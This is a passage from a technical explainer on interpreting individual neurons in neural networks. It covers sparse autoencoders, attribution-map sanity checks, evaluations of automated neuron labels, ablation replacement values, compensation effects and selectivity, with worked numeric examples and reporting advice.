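| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 100% | 84.3% |

The sparse autoencoders with coherent units lost some accuracy, and the one that lost almost none had units that were less coherent than the original layer's. The developers of a rival method trained these autoencoders and reported the figures, and a different setup might improve them. The loss of information is harder to dispute, because the autoencoders only approximate the original layer.

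Results can also vary between training runs. If a feature appears in one run but not in the next, it is hard to argue that the model itself contains it. Bağcı and colleagues trained each sparse autoencoder three times from different random starts. The most consistent type, the Archetypal one, averaged 87% similarity between the features of different runs. DUNE reached 92%, but it has no random starting weights, so its test was easier.

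A direction can also represent a real property of the input that the model doesn't use. Walker and colleagues trained networks to classify randomly coloured pictures of clothing. A linear probe could identify the colour from the hidden activations, although colour was useless for the task. A sparse autoencoder trained on those activations could therefore produce a colour feature that plays no part in the classification. Walker and colleagues also cite work that found sparse autoencoders performed disappointingly on practical tasks.

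One proposal is to replace the activations with centroids. A centroid is the gradient of the plain sum of a layer's or block's outputs with respect to its inputs, so it describes what that part of the network does with an input. In the clothing test, a probe trained on centroids could identify the colour only to the extent that colour helped with the task. On a set of ten ImageNet classes, features learned from DINOv2's centroids were more useful for classifying new images than features learned from activations. But opposite effects can cancel in a plain sum, as they did for $h_1 + 2h_2$, so a centroid can miss an input that strongly affects two outputs in opposite directions.

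## Testing a claim about a neuron

Calling a neuron a "wheel detector" can mean that the wheels in one photograph activated it, that it responds to wheels in general and to little else, or that the model uses it to recognise cars. Any one of these claims can be true when the other two are false, so each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| These input features drive the neuron | Change the features and measure the neuron | The neuron changes no more than when we change the same number of random features |
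| The neuron represents this concept | Predict its activation on new inputs | It is often inactive when the concept is present, or active when it is absent |
| The model uses the neuron for this output | Change the neuron and measure the output | The output stays the same, even when we stop other neurons from compensating |

### Changing the input features

To test an attribution map, we replace some input features with their baseline values and measure the neuron again. The neuron $h_2 = \max(0,\ 3x_2 - x_1)$ has attributions of −2 and 3 at the input (2, 1). If these were the separate effects of the two inputs, removing $x_1$ would raise the neuron by 2 and removing $x_2$ would lower it by 3.

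| Removed | Pre-activation | Activation | Change in activation | Change predicted from the attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| $x_1$ | 3 | 3 | +2 | +2 |
| $x_2$ | −2 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The prediction fails for $x_2$ because ReLU keeps the activation from falling below zero. The pre-activation falls by 3, from 1 to −2, but the activation falls by only 1, from 1 to 0.

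This mismatch shows that the effects of the two inputs on the activation don't simply add up, but not that the attribution is wrong. Integrated gradients describes what happens as both inputs rise together along a straight line from the baseline, whereas removing $x_2$ alone takes us to (2, 0), which is not on that line. For the same reason, an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that we can remove a feature without changing the activation. With $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), $x_2$ gets an attribution of zero, but removing it lowers the value from 1 to 0.

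The two numbers must agree exactly for the pre-activation of a neuron in the first hidden layer, because that pre-activation is a weighted sum of the inputs. A mismatch there means a mistake in the calculation, such as using the wrong neuron or baseline.

In deeper layers, testing the order of the features is more useful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes insertion curves, which start from a baseline such as a blurred image and add features in order of attribution size. If the attribution is good, the prediction should rise quickly. For a hidden neuron, we plot the neuron's value instead of the prediction. Adding $x_2$ first gives $h_2$ the values 0, 3 and 1, while adding $x_1$ first gives 0, 0 and 1. Features with negative attributions lower the curve when added, so testing them separately is clearer.

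The curve needs a stronger baseline than a random order, such as the map of another neuron in the same layer. If that map raises our neuron's activation just as quickly, our map probably highlights the conspicuous parts of the image and nothing specific to the neuron.

### Randomising the weights

A map can also look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the new maps with the originals.

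Maps made with the plain gradient changed substantially, but those made with guided backpropagation hardly changed even when every layer was random, so guided backpropagation can't be explaining what the network learned. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, a bird was still recognisable in the maps after several blocks of layers had become random, but the rank correlation between the signed attributions fell to about zero almost immediately.

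Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or its change from the baseline. With a black baseline, the black background of a handwritten digit therefore gets zero attribution whatever the weights are, so the digit's outline remains visible even after they are randomised. The information about the network is in the signs and relative sizes of the attributions, and maps of absolute values discard the signs.

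In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training data but did no better than chance on new images. Their integrated gradients maps still showed the shape of the digit, so a reader could have mistaken them for maps of a working model.

When we apply the test to a hidden neuron, we should randomise the neuron's own layer and the ones below it. Layers above the neuron have no effect on its attribution, so randomising from the output downwards leaves the map unchanged until we reach the neuron's layer. It is also best to attribute the pre-activation, in case the random weights leave the neuron inactive.

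Later work disputes what the test shows:

- *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results can depend on the way the new weights are generated.
- *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they also depend on the data. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version, because its maps highlighted the right object for the trained networks and looked different for a random one.
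- *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that some similarity is reasonable. Randomising only the top layers leaves some statistics of the network's activations nearly unchanged, so a method with little noise should give partly similar maps. A method can even improve its score by adding random noise to its maps.

The choice of similarity measure also matters. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of VGG16 barely changed the maps from a method called SplitLRP by two measures, which stayed at about 0.99 and 1.00, but a third measure, SSIM, dropped to between 0.45 and 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026), however, leaves out SSIM on the grounds that such scores can stay misleadingly high after randomisation.

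*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of a weather-forecasting network, compares the trained network's map with a random network's map. As controls, it also compares each map with the input, and the maps of random networks with one another, to show how much similarity comes from the input alone. Both integrated gradients and gradient × input responded clearly to the change of weights.

If the comparison includes such controls, failing the test is a good reason to distrust a map. Passing is weaker evidence that the map is right, because a method's output can depend on the weights and still attribute the neuron's value to the wrong features.

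### Predicting the neuron on new inputs

To test whether a neuron represents a concept, we fix the label first, then use it to predict the neuron's activation on inputs we didn't use to choose the label. Some of these inputs should activate the neuron, and some should contain the concept, whether or not they activate the neuron. We can't take the second group from the neuron's top examples, because those all activate it.

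Suppose we label $h_2$ an $x_2$ detector. If the label were right, $h_2$ would be active at (4, 1), where $x_2$ is present, but its pre-activation there is 3 − 4 = −1. The label fails because it leaves out the absence of $x_1$, which $h_2$ also encodes.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. GPT-4 had also scored each label by using it to predict the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons from those that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all labelled neurons.

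For each label, another language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The researchers checked whether the sentences activated the neuron. They also collected text that did activate the neuron and checked whether it fitted the label.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of inputs fitting the label that activated the neuron | 0.64 |
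| Recall | Share of activating inputs that fitted the label | 0.50 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.56 |

A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day.

GPT-4's scores missed such errors because each was based on only ten pieces of text, five containing the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one piece of text in a thousand contains "2001", the five random pieces have only about a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake. Across the 300 neurons, GPT-4's score had a slight negative correlation with F1 (−0.1).

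The test was strict in that it counted any activation above zero, however weak. Both models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest as a judgement of automatic labelling. The sampling problem remains, because however good the labeller is, its score will be misleading if the examples can't expose its errors.

Later evaluations try to avoid this problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) sets out a common framework that compares a neuron's activations with the presence of the concept in each input. It rejects comparing a description with a "correct" one, because a neuron with several meanings may not have a single correct description, and some visual patterns have no name.

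People can judge whether a concept is present, but having them rate enough inputs from the neuron's whole range is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduced the number of ratings about thirtyfold by choosing more informative inputs, and another fivefold by combining different people's answers with Bayes' rule. Together, these changes cut the study's estimated cost from $108,000 to $720. The study compared five methods for describing neurons in image networks. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, did best by a clear margin.

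An average score can hide poor descriptions. When Arora and colleagues tested ADAG on the Dallas question, its descriptions of what drives each group of neurons scored from 0.44 for "say Austin" to 0.98 for "state". The scores also come from the same prompts that the descriptions were based on, so they are evidence that the descriptions summarise those prompts well, but not that they would hold for new ones.

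### Zero, average or exchanged values

A neuron can represent a concept that the model doesn't use for the output we care about. To test whether the model uses the neuron for that output, we run the model on an input, replace the neuron's value, let the later layers run as usual, and measure how much the output changes.

The replacement can be zero, the neuron's average over a dataset, or its value on another input. In the small network, the output $y = h_1 - 2h_2 + 3h_3$ is 3 at the input (2, 1), where $h_2$ is 1. At (1, 2), $h_2$ is 5, so the average of $h_2$ over the two inputs is 3.

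| Replacement for $h_2$ at (2, 1) | New value of $h_2$ | Output $y$ | Change in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | – |
| Zero | 0 | 5 | +2 |
| Average | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Value at (1, 2) | 5 | −5 | −8 |

Setting the neuron to zero raises the output and the other two replacements lower it, although $h_2$ has a weight of −2 in every case. Each result compares the neuron's actual value with a different alternative:

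- Zero removes everything the neuron contributes. It is an ordinary value for many ReLU neurons, but a neuron that is always strongly active never has it.
- The average keeps the neuron's usual contribution and removes only what is particular to this input. It may still be a value that the neuron rarely has.
- An exchanged value comes from a real input, so it is usually realistic for the neuron, although the rest of the layer still has its values from the original input. It tests whether the neuron carries a particular difference between the two inputs.

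The choice of replacement value affects real networks too. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated increasing numbers of channels in image classifiers and found that setting them to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. An ablation result is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the replacement value.

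Huang and colleagues exchanged neuron values between prompts to test whether GPT-4's labels identified neurons that the model uses. In one example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" while some of its neurons are set to the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001.

Neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as randomly chosen ones on most tasks; only those labeled for numbers did better. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words did much better still. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron was enough to change the answer. This is a demanding standard, because a neuron may contribute to the answer without determining it alone.

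### How other neurons compensate

An output that doesn't change after an ablation is weak evidence that the model ignored the neuron. The neuron may have duplicates, or a later layer may respond to its absence. Suppose a neuron $h$ is at 5 and the rest of the network computes

$$b = \max(0,\ 5 - h), \qquad y = h + b$$

Normally $b$ is 0 and $y$ is 5. If we set $h$ to zero, $b$ rises to 5 and $y$ stays at 5. The ablation correctly shows that the output doesn't need $h$, but it doesn't show that $h$ supplied the whole output before we removed it. We can show that by setting $h$ to zero while holding $b$ at its original value of 0, which makes the output fall to 0.

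Kamath and colleagues' "Aunt Sally" experiment showed signs that attention heads compensate for one another. Anyone testing a single neuron should therefore report results both with the later layers free to respond and with them held fixed.

Because neurons can duplicate one another, we need to ablate them in groups, but there are too many possible groups to test them all. Arora and colleagues note in their paper on Matryoshka attribution that a complete account of $n$ components would require $2^n$ runs of the model, which is more than $10^{19}$ for 64 neurons. In practice, we have to choose a few groups, such as neurons with similar attributions, and compare each with random groups of the same size from the same layer.

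The effects of removing a neuron can also cancel out in the measurement. If the classifier gets worse at one class and better at others, its overall accuracy may stay the same.

### Selective neurons and important neurons

Researchers often assume that a neuron with a clear meaning must be important. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

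Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.6.

They removed the neurons or channels one at a time and measured how much worse the network became. In a network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage (0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was negative (−0.428), so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no correlation in the later ones.

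Removing a neuron that responds to one class may lower accuracy only for that class, which hardly changes the average accuracy across classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* confirmed this on a classifier of 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50%. Removing more selective units did more damage to the class most affected, so selectivity is a reasonable guide to a unit's importance for particular classes.

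Another objection is that removing one unit at a time misses duplicates. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment that removed several units together and suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided ablation by changing the training objective to discourage selectivity. One network's accuracy rose by more than 2%. In another, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing any accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity made all their networks worse. These results show that networks can work well without selective units, but not that a normally trained network makes no use of the ones it has. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important early in training,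 which tests on finished networks can't detect.

Two more recent ablation studies support the importance of selective neurons. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), switching off class-specific neurons in an audio model reduced performance on those classes more than switching off random neurons did. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) switched off 28 neurons in a language model, about 0.006% of the total. Performance fell by 17.8% when these were the neurons whose impact scores differed most between a benchmark's questions and random text. Switching off the neurons with the highest average impact, or random neurons, had a negligible effect. But an impact score isn't a plain activation, so this result is stronger evidence for comparing neurons' impact between inputs than for the importance of selectivity as Morcos and colleagues measured it.

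*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) gives the clearest case of selective neurons that are poor targets for intervention. Singh and Krishna studied a model that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images, and identified 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy noise that makes the reconstructions worse. They then ran the model on noisy scenes, but set chosen neurons to the values they had on clean scenes. The table shows how much of the lost quality this recovered, measured by the correlation with the true scene.

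| Neurons given clean values | Quality recovered |
|---|---|
| The 36 speckle-selective neurons | −2.5% |
| 64 neurons chosen by attribution | 44.7% |
| 64 neurons whose activations speckle changed most | 29.1% |
| 64 random neurons | 0.2–5.1% |
| The 64 neurons chosen by attribution, with values from the wrong clean scene | −20.2% |

Each group of 64 neurons came from the first layer and made up about 2% of it. A neuron's attribution score was its change between the clean and noisy runs, multiplied by the gradient of the reconstruction quality. Singh and Krishna chose the neurons using one set of scenes and tested them on another.

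The last row compares changes scaled to the same size. Values from the right scene recovered 44.4%, while values from the wrong scene made the reconstruction worse. This rules out the possibility that any large change to these neurons would help, so the neurons carry information about the particular scene.

Singh and Krishna also repaired the 64 neurons while holding the 36 selective ones at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the improvement remained, so the repair hardly depends on changing the selective neurons. Those neurons may still be useful, because holding their values fixed preserves whatever they were already contributing. The useful neurons may be in a different place in other models. In a model trained on ordinary photographs, repairs worked best in the third layer instead of the first.

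### What to report

A map or ablation result is useful to others only if they can find the same neuron and repeat the calculation. A report should state at least the following:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Neuron index | Software may count from zero or one. Singh and Krishna number blocks from one and attention heads from zero, and say so. |
| Layer | An index identifies a neuron only within one layer. For a language model, the report should also say whether the value comes before or after the layer's mixing matrix. |
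| Position | Two neurons in one channel look at different parts of the image. |
| Pre-activation or activation | The two can give different maps because, as Hesse and colleagues note, values after a ReLU hide inhibition. |
| Weights of any combination | Different weights can reverse the sign of an input's attribution. |
| Baseline or replacement value | Setting $h_2$ to zero raises $y$, and setting it to its average lowers it. |
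| Input set | The same neuron can suggest different labels in different datasets. |
| Selection rule | Activation, influence and conductance select different neurons. |
| Number of neurons examined | A striking example is weaker evidence if it is the best of many. |

Papers can easily leave out the last of these, because the neurons that didn't make a good picture never appear in them. If a label would fit 1% of neurons by chance, examining 1,000 neurons should turn up about ten that fit it. A chance match also becomes more likely when a researcher tries several images, layers, baselines or group sizes before choosing which to show. Singh and Krishna tried six group sizes before settling on 64 neurons, but they fixed the group before measuring it on new scenes, so the choice could not inflate the final result.
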